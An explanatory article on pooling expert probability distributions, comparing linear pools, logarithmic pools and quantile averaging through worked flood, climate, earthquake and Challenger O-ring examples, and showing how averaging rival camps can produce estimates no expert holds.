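# Pooling incompatible expert models: how averaging rival camps can yield a distribution no expert holds

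## What does it mean to pool expert opinions?

Opinion pooling merges several people's probabilities into one probability or one distribution. Governments, engineers and forecasters do it when they need a single figure to work with but experts have given different answers to an uncertain question. They usually take some kind of average, which is sensible for many purposes. But when the experts disagree because they hold rival models of how the world works, the average can fall on a value that every one of them thinks very unlikely. How serious this problem is depends partly on which average the analyst uses.

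The opinions to be pooled come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts state their beliefs as probabilities. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say it is required when existing data and models cannot provide the information needed. If the question is whether an event will happen, each expert gives a probability. If it concerns a quantity, such as a number of deaths, each expert gives a distribution, normally by naming a few points on it. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, an elicitation study covering three African countries, explains that experts are usually asked for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The 50th is the expert's best estimate, and the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between the other two.

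*The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler, explains why a decision analyst would pool opinions. A formal Bayesian analysis takes a single distribution as its input, so a decision maker who has consulted several experts must combine their distributions into one. Elkin and Pettigrew give other reasons in *Opinion Pooling* (2024). A policymaker may want a summary, a researcher may want to check the track record of a group as a whole, or a court may need to establish how likely a company's board collectively thought some harm was.

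Pooling by formula means computing a result from the experts' separate answers as they stand. In consensus by discussion, the experts meet, usually with a facilitator, and try to agree on an answer.

### Three rules

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of three climate experts who estimate the probability that the world will warm by more than one degree Celsius over the next two decades. Their estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

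The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here P₁(A) is the first expert's probability for event A, and w₁ is the weight the pool gives that expert. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. With equal weights, the climate panel's pooled probability is 0.5. For a quantity, the analyst applies the same formula to the experts' probability densities at each possible value. Dietrich and List trace the rule to Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), a survey with an annotated bibliography, is still the classic review.

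The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. It is the weighted geometric average, rescaled:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

Here x is one of the possible outcomes, and c is the constant that makes the results sum to one. The panel's geometric mean for the event is the cube root of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, about 0.472. The mean for the event not happening is the cube root of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, which is the same number. Rescaling the two means to sum to one makes each 0.5.

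For a yes-or-no event there is a simpler way to see what this rule does. Divide the pooled probability of the event by the pooled probability of its absence. The constant c cancels, and what remains is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the pool = w₁ × (log-odds of expert 1) + … + wₙ × (log-odds of expert n)

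*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes the logarithmic pool as averaging log-odds, whereas the linear pool averages probabilities. The panel's odds are 3/7, 1 and 7/3, and their natural logarithms are about −0.85, 0 and 0.85. These average to zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

The two rules agree here only because the panel is symmetrical around one half. If the first expert answers 0.001 instead of 0.3, the linear pool falls to 0.40 and the logarithmic pool falls to 0.12, because the modest change in probability is a very large change in log-odds. If any expert answers exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the others think. If the experts between them rule out every outcome, the formula yields no distribution, so Dietrich and List define the logarithmic pool only for experts who give each outcome some probability.

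The third rule, quantile averaging, works only for quantities:

F⁻¹(θ) = w₁F₁⁻¹(θ) + w₂F₂⁻¹(θ) + … + wₙFₙ⁻¹(θ)

F₁⁻¹(θ) is the value below which the first expert puts a probability of θ. The pool's median is therefore the average of the experts' medians, its 95th percentile is the average of their 95th percentiles, and so on. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the forecasting literature, traces the method to Vincent in 1912 and explains graphically how it differs from the linear pool. When each expert's cumulative distribution is drawn as a curve, the linear pool averages the curves vertically, at a fixed value, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally, at a fixed probability. Quantile averaging can't be applied meaningfully to the climate panel, because the event either happens or doesn't. If the event were coded as 1 and its absence as 0, the averaged quantiles would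 include one third and two thirds, which are not possible outcomes.

Two disease forecasts show how the three rules differ. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) uses two normal distributions for a number of new cases, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Quantile averaging averages both values, giving a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool also has a mean of 110, but it is bimodal, with a peak near each forecast's mean. The logarithmic pool, which the paper does not work out for this pair, is a normal distribution with a mean of 116, because multiplying densities gives more weight to the more confident forecast.

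| Rule | Climate panel (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) | Disease forecasts: mean | Disease forecasts: central 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 110 | 87 to 127 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.5 | 116 | 106 to 126 |
| Quantile averaging | does not apply | 110 | 98 to 122 |

Pooling rules differ in what they assume the experts' distributions represent. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) explain the assumptions behind two of these rules in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*. An analyst who uses the linear pool treats the forecasts as alternative accounts of the future and each weight as the probability that its account is the true one. The differences between the forecasts are then real uncertainty, which the pool should keep. An analyst who averages quantiles treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one true distribution, so the differences are error that should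 cancel out. Neither interpretation is right in general. If two forecasters differ because only one of them believes immunity wanes, treating their disagreement as noise looks hard to defend.

### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are the most common choice, and not knowing which experts are better is enough to justify them. Howerton and colleagues call them surprisingly robust in many applications.

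A client can also set the weights by judgment. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a version in which the client only ranks the experts, and each expert's weight is proportional to their rank counted from the bottom. With three experts, the weights from first to last are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the client ranks the climate panel with the most cautious expert first and the most alarmed last, both the linear and the logarithmic pool come to about 0.43.

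The third source of weights is a test, as in Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, also called seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, which applies the method, explains that the seed questions should be close in subject to the real ones. Each expert gets a calibration score, which measures whether the true answers fall between the expert's stated percentiles as often as they should. Over 20 seed questions, an expert who gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles should see about one answer fall below the lowest figure, one above the highest, and nine in each of the gaps between. Each expert also gets an information score, which rewards narrow distributions because experts could otherwise play safe by giving wide ones.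 The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in a linear pool.

The case for testing is that many experts do badly. Across 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. But the test also has weaknesses. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports two standing criticisms, that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives experts their best expected score when they report exactly what they believe. It adds a third criticism, that if the seed questions are related, a single anomaly can spoil many answers, and a perfectly calibrated expert may score very low for missing it.

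A mathematical criterion can also pick the weights, with odd results. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) tried this on four experts who had estimated the survival probability of a piece of equipment at 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. Making the pool as uninformative as possible gave all the weight to the second expert. A method that treated the weights as uncertain made them nearly equal. The pooled distributions still came out much alike, but this is reassuring only for panels whose members, like these, are not far apart.

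A client might want to give the ice specialist more weight on ice and the emissions specialist more weight on emissions. This does not work in a linear pool, because weights that vary from event to event can produce numbers that are not probabilities. If the first member of the climate panel alone decides the probability that warming exceeds one degree (0.3) and the second alone decides the probability that it does not (0.5), the two numbers sum to 0.8 instead of one.

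### Does the order of steps matter?

After pooling, analysts usually take further steps, such as adding up the probabilities of detailed outcomes to get the probability of a broader one, or revising the result when news arrives. It would be convenient if these steps gave the same answer whether they came before or after the pooling.

A pooling rule has the marginalisation property if pooling and then summing probabilities gives the same result as summing and then pooling. The linear pool has this property because it is itself a sum. The logarithmic pool does not, as an example from Elkin and Pettigrew shows. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan gives them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If the analyst first merges the two kinds of rain, both men give rain a probability of 1/2, and so does the logarithmic pool. If the analyst pools the three outcomes first,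 the probability of no rain is about 0.515, even though both men put it at 1/2, because they differ over how hard it might rain. The linear pool gives 1/2 in either order.

Dietrich and List offer two practical arguments for wanting this property. A panel can consider one event at a time, and nobody can shift the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But they doubt that the property makes sense for every event. The group's probability for "snow or wind" would have to depend only on the probability each member gives that odd compound, not on what they think of snow and wind separately. They also note that linear pooling can destroy the experts' shared judgment that two events are independent, a drawback that matters a good deal for causal questions.

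A pooling method is externally Bayesian if pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating on a piece of evidence gives the same result as updating each expert and then pooling. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the term to Madansky in 1964. Suppose the climate panel learns something that is four times as likely if warming will exceed one degree as if it will not. By Bayes' rule, each expert's odds are multiplied by four, so 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become about 0.63, 0.80 and 0.90. The linear pool of these new figures is 0.778, but pooling first gives 0.5, which updates to 0.8. The logarithmic pool gives 0.8 in both orders. Updating multiplies each expert's probabilities by the same factor L, and the pool raises those factors to the powers w₁ to wₙ. Since the weights sum to one, the product of the factors is L again.

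The gap between 0.778 and 0.8 is small, but Dietrich and List point out that any gap lets someone who controls the release of information influence the result by choosing when to release it. They limit the argument to experts who share their evidence. If several experts separately reach 0.9 from private evidence, the group has reason to go higher, but the linear and logarithmic pools both stay at 0.9.

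With more than two possible outcomes, a rule that reproduces the experts' opinion when they all agree can have both properties only if it follows one expert. Such a rule must be a linear pool if it satisfies marginalisation, as Aczél and Wagner and, separately, McConway proved at the start of the 1980s. Madansky had already shown that a linear pool is externally Bayesian for all possible opinions only when one expert has all the weight.

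Elkin and Pettigrew do not think this is a strong objection to the linear pool, because they doubt that weights should stay fixed when evidence comes in. An expert who thought the evidence likely has proved a better guide than one who thought it unlikely, and deserves more influence. Under a 1968 result of Raiffa's, each expert's new weight is the old weight multiplied by the probability that expert had given to the evidence, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Suppose the climate panel's evidence had a probability of 0.8 if warming will exceed one degree and 0.2 if it will not. The experts then gave it probabilities of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, and their weights move from a third each to about 0.25, 0.33 and 0.41. With those weights, the linear pool of the updated opinions is 0.8, the same as pooling first and then updating. This reweighting applies Bayes' rule to the question of which expert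 is right, and it fits the interpretation of the linear pool in which each weight is the probability that the expert's account is the true one.

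## How can a pool produce an estimate that nobody believes?

Suppose two camps of hydrologists use different models to estimate how far a river will rise above its usual level in the worst flood of the next fifty years. Camp A estimates a normal distribution with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and camp B estimates one with a mean of 6 metres and the same standard deviation. If an analyst pools the two with equal weights, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and quantile averaging all give a mean of 4 metres, but each camp sees only about a 2% chance that the flood will peak between 3 and 5 metres.

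The rules differ in how much probability they put near that mean:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of 3 to 5 metres | Chance of more than 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.3% | almost 0 |
| Camp B | 6 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Linear pool | 4 | 2.06 | 2.3% | 48.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4 | 0.5 | 95.4% | 2.3% |
| Quantile averaging | 4 | 0.5 | 95.4% | 2.3% |

If the town builds a 5-metre wall, the linear pool gives the river about an even chance of topping it, while the other two rules give about a 1 in 44 chance.

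### How summaries of the linear pool lose the split

The linear pool is a mixture, so drawing a value from it means tossing a fair coin to choose a camp and then drawing from that camp's distribution. As Howerton and colleagues explain, the pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. Here that is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, which gives the standard deviation of 2.06. About 94% of the variance comes from the difference between the camps' means, and the other 6% from the uncertainty within each camp.

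The pool's density peaks at about 2 metres and about 6 metres. At 4 metres, four standard deviations from either mean, each camp's density is e⁻⁸, or about 1/3000, of its peak. The pool has the same density there as each camp, but its peaks are half as high as theirs because only one camp contributes to each, so its density at 4 metres is about 1/1500 of its density at a peak.

The linear pool's probability for any event is an average of the experts' probabilities, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. If both camps give the middle range 2.3%, so does the pool. The estimate that nobody believes comes from summarising the pooled distribution.

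The mean is 4, the least likely value between the two peaks. The median is also 4, but it is unstable. If the analyst raises camp A's weight from 50% to 51%, the median falls to about 3.03, while the mean falls only to 3.96. Adding an error bar doesn't help much, because a reader who sees "4 ± 2.06" and pictures a bell curve will assign about 37% probability to the range from 3 to 5, sixteen times the pool's probability for that range.

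Percentiles can mislead in the same way. The pool's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the three that experts are usually asked for, are 1.36, 4 and 6.64. A normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.6 has the same three percentiles. It would fairly describe a panel whose members all had a best guess of 4 but were unsure about it, and it gives the range from 3 to 5 a probability of 47%. A reader who saw only the three published figures could not tell which panel produced them.

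Even a plot of the whole distribution may not reveal the camps, because two camps do not always make two peaks. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, give the condition, which they trace to Helguerro in 1904. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks if and only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards further out. When the means are that far apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there and the mixture has a low point between two peaks. With closer means, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint and the mixture has a single peak.

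The flood camps are eight standard deviations apart, so their split is obvious on a plot. They would merge into one peak if their means were within a metre of each other. Just beyond that threshold, the dip between the peaks is shallow, and Schilling and colleagues calculate that a 36% dip requires a separation of about three standard deviations. Unequal weights raise the threshold, to about 2.7 standard deviations for a 70–30 split. Their example is the combined height of men and women, which textbooks often use to illustrate two peaks. In American survey data, the average heights of young men and women differ by 5.2 inches. Two peaks would require a difference of about 6.1 inches, so the combined curve has only one. A pool with a single peak is therefore weak evidence that the experts agree.

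### Why the logarithmic pool lands in the middle

The logarithmic pool of two normal distributions is itself normal. A normal density with mean m and standard deviation s is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2s²). Raising it to the power w multiplies the exponent by w, and multiplying two densities adds their exponents. The sum of two quadratic expressions in x is another quadratic, so the result is another normal density. Collecting the terms gives its precision, which is one divided by the variance, and its mean:

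precision of the pool = w₁/s₁² + w₂/s₂²

mean of the pool = (w₁m₁/s₁² + w₂m₂/s₂²) ÷ (precision of the pool)

Each camp has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4. The pool's precision is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean is (½ × 4 × 2 + ½ × 4 × 6) ÷ 4 = 4. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) describe the general pattern in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*. If the experts' distributions come from the same exponential family, such as the normal, so does the pool, and its parameters are weighted averages of theirs.

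The first formula does not contain the means, so if camp B expected a flood of 60 metres, the pool would move to 31 metres and its standard deviation would still be 0.5.

The pool favours the middle because it takes the geometric mean of the two camps' densities. At 2 metres, camp A's best guess, A's density is at its peak, but camp B considers the value practically impossible. B's density there is e⁻³² times its peak, or about one part in 80 trillion, and the geometric mean of the two fractions is e⁻¹⁶. At 4 metres, which both camps consider very unlikely, each density is e⁻⁸ times its peak, so the geometric mean is also e⁻⁸. The pooled density is therefore about 3,000 times as high at 4 metres as at 2 metres.

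Before rescaling, the area under the combined curve is only e⁻⁸, so the constant c in the formula multiplies the curve by about 3,000. That constant is a good measure of how badly the experts conflict, but it can't be recovered from the finished distribution.

The logarithmic pool lacks the marginalisation property, and the example also shows how large the effect can be. If the analyst asks each camp for the probability that the flood will peak between 3 and 5 metres and pools the two answers, the result is 2.3%. If the analyst instead pools the full distributions and then calculates the probability of the same range, the result is 95%.

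The single peak in the middle comes partly from the thin tails of the normal distribution. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upwards. Normal densities are log-concave, and a log-concave density can have only one peak. Carvalho and colleagues prove that pooling log-concave densities logarithmically always gives a log-concave density, and that no other pooling rule guarantees this. They treat the guarantee as an advantage because some sampling algorithms rely on log-concavity.

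Heavier tails can stop the logarithmic pool from peaking between the camps. Suppose the analyst represents the camps by Cauchy distributions, which look like normal ones in the centre but have much heavier tails, with centres at 2 and 6 and a scale of 0.5. The pool then has two peaks, close to 2 and 6, and its density at 4 is about half as high as at the peaks. Experts who give only three percentiles don't specify how heavy their tails are, so an analyst who fits a curve to those percentiles may be deciding, without meaning to, whether the pool concentrates midway between the camps.

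Quantile averaging gives the same answer as the logarithmic pool with less calculation. Each quantile of camp A is 2 + 0.5z and each quantile of camp B is 6 + 0.5z, where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. Their average is 4 + 0.5z, a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two rules agree here only because the camps, unlike the two disease forecasts, have equal spreads.

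Quantile averaging merges the two camps' estimates even when the distributions have heavy tails, turning the two Cauchy distributions into one centred on 4. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts' distributions are. Disagreement about location does not affect the pool's spread, whatever shape the distributions have.

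### What happens when an expert says "impossible"?

If any expert assigns an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, so every expert has a veto over every outcome. Weighting does not prevent this, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. An expert with a weight of 1% has the same veto as one with a weight of 50%. Carvalho and colleagues list this among the rule's known limitations.

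Suppose camp A decides that the river cannot rise more than 4 metres, because beyond that it would spill into a neighbouring valley, and cuts its distribution off there. This barely changes camp A's distribution, which had only about 1 part in 32,000 of its probability above 4 metres. The linear pool hardly changes either, but the logarithmic pool loses its entire upper half, including every outcome that camp B thinks at all likely.

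An expert can have much the same effect without assigning zero probability. If camp A keeps its normal distribution but narrows the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, its precision rises from 4 to 100. The logarithmic pool then has a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so camp B has almost no influence, although its weight is still one half. This result is hard to defend if camp A is merely overconfident.

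If the experts' ranges do not overlap at all, the three rules give three different kinds of answer. Let camp A spread its probability evenly between 1 and 3 metres and rule out everything else, and let camp B do the same between 5 and 7:

- The linear pool puts half its probability on each range.
- The logarithmic pool does not exist, since the camps between them rule out every value.
- Quantile averaging spreads its probability evenly between 3 and 5 metres, so it puts 100% on values that both camps have declared impossible.

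The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging both put probability in the middle, between the camps. When the experts' distributions don't overlap, the logarithmic pool visibly fails, but quantile averaging still produces an ordinary-looking distribution with no sign of the problem.

### Who gets invited

When each expert gets equal weight, the result depends on how many members of each camp are on the panel. With five from each camp, the linear pool gives a 49% chance of a flood above 5 metres, and the logarithmic pool gives 2.3%. If the organiser then adds ten hydrologists from camp B, that camp has 15 of the 20 seats. The linear pool's probability rises to 73%. The logarithmic pool's mean rises to 5 metres while its standard deviation stays at 0.5, so its probability rises to 50%.

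Nobody on the panel has changed their mind. If the newcomers use the same river model and data as the rest of camp B, they add very little new evidence. The organiser may have chosen them for innocent reasons, such as which institutes replied to emails.

One remedy is to give each camp equal weight, however many members it has, but the analyst then has to decide what counts as a camp. If camp B contains two versions of the same model and the analyst counts them as separate camps, camp A's weight falls from a half to a third and the pooled mean rises from 4 to 4.67 metres. Equal weighting would also give a single eccentric expert in a camp of their own as much weight as a camp of fifty.

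### Yes-or-no events

Suppose the panel only has to estimate the probability that the flood will exceed 4 metres. Camp A answers 0.00003 and camp B answers 0.99997. The linear and logarithmic pools are both 0.5, as they would be if every hydrologist on the panel had answered 0.5.

When experts estimate a quantity, the linear pool preserves the split between camps until somebody summarises the pooled distribution. For a yes-or-no event, any pooling rule gives a single probability, which hides the split, though a histogram of the experts' answers would still show two peaks. The averages that surveys report for the probability of an AI catastrophe are pooled probabilities of this kind.

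The two panels may be interchangeable for a bet on the flood at fixed odds, but not for deciding what to do next. If the panel is split over which river model is right, a study that settled the question would move the probability of a flood close to zero or one, and might be worth paying a lot for. If everyone is unsure, there may be no such study to commission.

Pooled probabilities often match no expert's answer, even when the experts aren't split into extreme camps. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a meteorologist who must give the governor of Florida one number for the chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. Three weather models put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 31%. If the 70% model reflects information the others lack, the governor would probably want to know that before deciding on an evacuation.

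Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, give a similar case, with three experts at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2. The average is 0.383, and they object that the distant first expert has too much influence on it. In their method, a computer repeatedly replaces each expert's opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, giving more weight to those closer to the expert's own. The three opinions converge on 0.3175. Carvalho and Larson call this a consensus, but no expert has agreed to it. The method also gives more influence to experts who have like-minded colleagues on the panel, which is doubtful if they agree because they share a model.

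### The case for each rule

The linear pool's main attraction is that it doesn't rule out any outcome that a camp takes seriously. But Howerton and colleagues report a theorem that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself well calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. Otherwise it tends to be too wide. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) starts from this problem and proposes averaging quantiles instead. It proves that, with equal weights, quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool and always a smaller variance. In tests on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey, quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow.

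Cooke's evidence, by contrast, favors the equally weighted linear pool over the quantile average. Cooke compared the rules on 49 elicitation studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts had answered 580 calibration questions. A test at the 5% level rejected the statistical accuracy of the quantile average in 28 studies, 15 of them even at the 0.1% level. It rejected that of the linear pool in only two. Two of the 49 studies had experts whose 90% ranges did not overlap. The quantile average did well in one and extremely badly in the other, depending on where the true answers lay relative to the experts' ranges, which nobody could have known in advance.

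Other comparisons are mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, list some studies of electricity prices that favour one rule, some that favour the other, and a study of wave heights in which the two did equally well. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, report that each rule can be better in a different part of the same distribution. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages the cumulative curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and they use past data to set the angle. This makes sense for their application, weekly COVID-19 deaths, but a panel asked about one flood in fifty years has no such record.

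A plausible reason the first two results conflict is that economic forecasters mostly look at the same data and differ by modest amounts, so much of their disagreement is noise. If so, the growth and inflation results are weak evidence about panels with rival camps, and I would give Cooke's more weight for such panels.

Quantile averaging is clearly right for a different task, interpolation. Cooke describes experts who have given distributions for the width of a pollution plume 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, when the analyst needs the width at 15. A linear pool could be wider than the distribution at 20 kilometres, which is absurd, while averaging the quantiles gives a sensible result in between. But the flood camps are describing the same flood, not two different places, so there is no intermediate case for the average to describe.

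The best argument for the logarithmic pool is that it favors outcomes that all the experts consider plausible. Neyman illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, so she gives it 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert has done the same with the second bed. The linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is surely closer to what the two experts would conclude if they talked to each other. A low probability often means that an expert has evidence against an outcome, and the logarithmic pool gives that evidence more weight than the linear pool does.

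The argument also has a mathematical version. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* notes that the logarithmic pool has the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence to the experts' distributions. This is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, but it depends on the direction in which it is taken. From the pool to the experts, it heavily penalises a pool for putting probability where an expert puts almost none. In the flood example, the logarithmic pool then scores 8 and the linear pool 15.3, where lower is better. From the experts to the pool, it heavily penalises a pool for putting almost no probability where an expert puts a lot, and the logarithmic pool scores 8 and the linear pool 0.69. The analyst therefore still has to decide which mistake is worse, and for a town below a river it is surely worse to dismiss a flood that half the experts expect.

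The monster example also differs from the flood because both experts thought the third bed was a likely place (each gave it nearly 50%), while neither camp of hydrologists thinks 4 metres is likely. It is only the value on which the two camps' objections are most evenly balanced.

The middle would be reasonable if the camps were like two instruments measuring the same thing with independent random errors. But two such instruments, each with a standard error of 0.5 metres, would differ by at least 4 metres less than once in 50 million pairs of readings. An engineer who saw that gap would conclude that at least one instrument was broken and try to find out which, rather than average the readings.

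## When do experts disagree about a model and not just about a number?

Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular proportion. The Gutenberg–Richter law puts the number of earthquakes of magnitude m in an area at 10^(a − bm), where a reflects how active the area is and b sets how quickly the number falls as magnitude rises. If b is 1, each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses this law to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may accept the law but be unsure whether b is 0.9, 1 or 1.1 at a site, or they may doubt that the law holds near faults, where some seismologists use a characteristic earthquake model instead. In that model, a fault produces large earthquakes more often than the law would predict from its small ones.

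Uncertainty about b is parameter uncertainty, because everyone involved accepts the law that defines b. Seismologists who differ over whether that law holds near faults disagree about structure. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a model as a pair, M = (S, θ), of structural assumptions S and parameters θ whose meaning depends on S. A seismologist who rejects the law near a fault therefore has no value of b to offer there.

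The dispute over faults is still open. Page and Milner (2025), in *Testing Magnitude Distributions Near Faults in Modern PSHA Models* (PSHA is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), trace it to some large faults, such as the San Andreas in California, that have had few recent earthquakes compared with the rate of large ones that geologists infer. Page, Milner and Field (2026), in *Testing characteristic magnitude distributions in modern PSHA models*, compared the current hazard model for the western United States with 93 years of observed earthquakes. The model predicts too many large earthquakes in the regions where it produces characteristic distributions, which counts against the characteristic camp. An Italian study, *Seismotectonics-Driven Estimation of b-Value*, supports the characteristic camp. It estimates b at 0.65, while Italian hazard models often use values close to 1, and finds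 that the largest Italian earthquakes hardly follow the Gutenberg-Richter law.

### What averaging does in each case

Suppose an area has 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 per century. If b is 0.9, it should have about two of magnitude 7 per century, and if b is 1.1, about one every two centuries. Averaging the two slopes gives a b of 1 and one magnitude 7 earthquake per century. The result is another Gutenberg–Richter law, because the law allows every slope between 0.9 and 1.1. (This needs an unbroken range of values. Two experts who count two faults and three faults can't compromise on two and a half.)

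Averaging the two forecasts instead of the slopes gives 1.25 per century. The averaged forecasts no longer follow the law exactly, since they match a slope of 0.99 at magnitude 5 and 0.97 at magnitude 7. But the discrepancy is small, and each averaged forecast still matches an acceptable slope.

Rival models can leave a range of outcomes that neither predicts at any parameter value. For example, two camps of ecologists might forecast a lake's long-run algae level on a scale from 0 to 100, where the nutrient load can be anywhere from 0 to 10. In camp A's model, water plants keep the lake clear and the algae level off at twice the nutrient load, so the forecast is never above 20. In camp B's model, algae shade out the plants and level off at 80 plus twice the load, so the forecast is never below 80.

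Two members of camp A who put the load at 4 and 6 expect algae levels of 8 and 12. Averaging their loads gives 5, for which their model forecasts a level of 10. But at a load of 5, camp A's model gives 10 and camp B's gives 90, and the average is 50, which neither model produces at any load. Neither camp would expect a lake at 50 to stay there. Camp A would expect it to clear, and camp B would expect it to cloud over. David Keith's rule for climate experts, to average parameters but not models, is meant for cases like this.

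### Putting probabilities on models

Draper's complaint about ordinary statistical practice is that it allows for parameter uncertainty and ignores structure. Analysts search the data for the single best structure, then proceed as if they had known all along that it was right, and their error bars come out too narrow. The remedy Draper recommends is now usually called Bayesian model averaging. Each model makes its own forecast, and the analyst weights the forecasts by the probability of each model given the data:

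p(outcome | data) = Σ p(outcome | model k, data) × p(model k | data)

p(model k | data) ∝ p(data | model k) × p(model k)

This is a linear pool of models, weighted by Bayes' rule. A model gains weight if it gave the data a high probability, averaged over the parameter values it allowed beforehand.

One of Draper's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, and the shuttle had never flown below 53°F. Draper fitted six models to the 23 earlier flights and gave them equal prior probabilities. Each model gives a probability that the main O-ring in a joint would erode at 31°F:

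| Model | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Weight after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.282 |
| Temperature, logit curve | 0.90 | 0.286 |
| Temperature, probit curve | 0.85 | 0.300 |
| Temperature and leak-test pressure, logit curve | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Temperature and its square, logit curve | 0.54 | 0.063 |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.005 |

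Some people involved in the launch decision favoured the last view. An equal-weight pool of the six forecasts would be 0.70, but the model average is 0.88 because the data had nearly eliminated the no-effect model. Weighting the models by the evidence settled the dispute between camps, as a panel organiser would hope.

The method could not do the same for the other five models, whose curves almost coincide over the temperatures at which the shuttle had flown. In the discussion published with Draper's paper, Michael Lavine pointed out that if warm-weather flights kept accumulating, one model would eventually receive all the weight. The calculated uncertainty at 31°F would then shrink to zero, although the shuttle had never flown anywhere near that temperature.

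John Tukey objected that the combined result depends on how many similar models the analyst includes. If one model gives wide limits and the others give narrow ones, including twelve narrow models instead of three makes the combined limits much narrower, even though the wide one may be closest to reality. David Cox doubted that there was any source for the models' prior probabilities. A 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales had shown the results of 11 models with two pages of discussion, and Cox thought putting probabilities on the models might have added "an air of bogus quantification".

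The weights also depend on choices that barely affect the forecasts. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) considers a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Priors with scales of 10 and 100 are both practically flat over that range, but switching from the first to the second divides the model's posterior probability by about ten.

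### Is the true model on the list?

What a model's weight means depends on whether any of the models is true. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using 𝓜 for the list of models:

| Case | Where the true model is | What a weight can mean |
|---|---|---|
| 𝓜-closed | On the list, though nobody knows which one it is | The probability that this model is true |
| 𝓜-complete | Off the list, because it is too complex to use | How well this model stands in for the full one |
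| 𝓜-open | Off the list, and nobody can write it down | This model's share of a combined forecast |

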